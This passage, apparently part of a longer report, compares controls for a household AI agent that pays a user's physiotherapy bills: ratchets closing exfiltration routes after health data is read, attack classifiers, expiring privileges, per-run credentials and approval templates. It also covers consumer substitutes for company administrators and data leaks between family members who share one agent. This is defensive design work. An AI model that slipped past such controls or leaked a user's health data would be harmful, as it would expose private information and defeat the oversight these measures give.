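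As soon as the agent read Ana's appointments, a ratchet could close every route out of the agent except the payment and the confirmation. This would be a useful second barrier if a fault let health data reach another context. But the restriction applies to the whole task, and Silverlock acknowledges that broad rules will also block harmless actions.

The Forum gives more weight to classifiers that look for attacks, because fixed controls alone may make an agent less useful. It also notes that permissions for a single task don't suit recurring jobs well, and Ana's physiotherapy bill arrives every month. Microsoft would keep the agent's identity stable and put time limits on its privileges, while Silverlock would create new credentials for each run from an approved template. Ana could approve a template that lets the agent pay this clinic up to $240 a month when the dates match. The agent would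 then stop asking her each month, so she would lose the chance to notice a wrong invoice.

None of the three sources describes a test of the full set of controls it recommends, and Microsoft and Cloudflare sell products for applying those controls. The sources' agreement shows what security specialists consider good practice, but not how much harm that practice prevents.

### What a private user has instead of an administrator

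Microsoft and Silverlock write for organisations, where one person can request access and another can grant it. At home, Ana does both. The Forum does include users among those responsible for security, and notes that some are better equipped than others to judge the risks. These company controls need a substitute:

| In a company | For Ana |
|---|---|
| A named owner approves the agent's access and responds to incidents | She does both, so the maker should provide safe defaults and a stop button |
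| Policy owners write task templates and revise them using logs | The agent's maker writes them |
| Staff review access regularly and remove what is out of date | Permissions expire unless she renews them |
| Analysts look for dangerous combinations of permissions | The software warns her when a new connection creates one |
| All traffic passes through the company's network controls | The maker can do this on its own servers, but usually not on her laptop |
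| A security team searches detailed logs | She gets a short record in plain language |

Some company limits on agents apply even when an administrator wants to lift them. For example, Microsoft's identity service, Entra, blocks agents from many powerful roles no matter who consents. A consumer product can also set fixed limits for its users. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), Muse requires approval for every purchase and keeps a record of the permissions the user has approved. These features replace part of an administrator's work, but Muse also lets users choose how often it checks in with them, which a company might not let each employee decide.

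Silverlock doesn't fully solve the problem of one agent serving several people with different permissions, which arises in families as well as companies. If Ana and her father shared an agent and he asked which bills it had paid, the answer could reveal her treatment. Silverlock says a complete solution may not yet be possible, and suggests either isolating each person's work or using only data that everyone is allowed to see. For Ana and her father, separate agents would be simpler.
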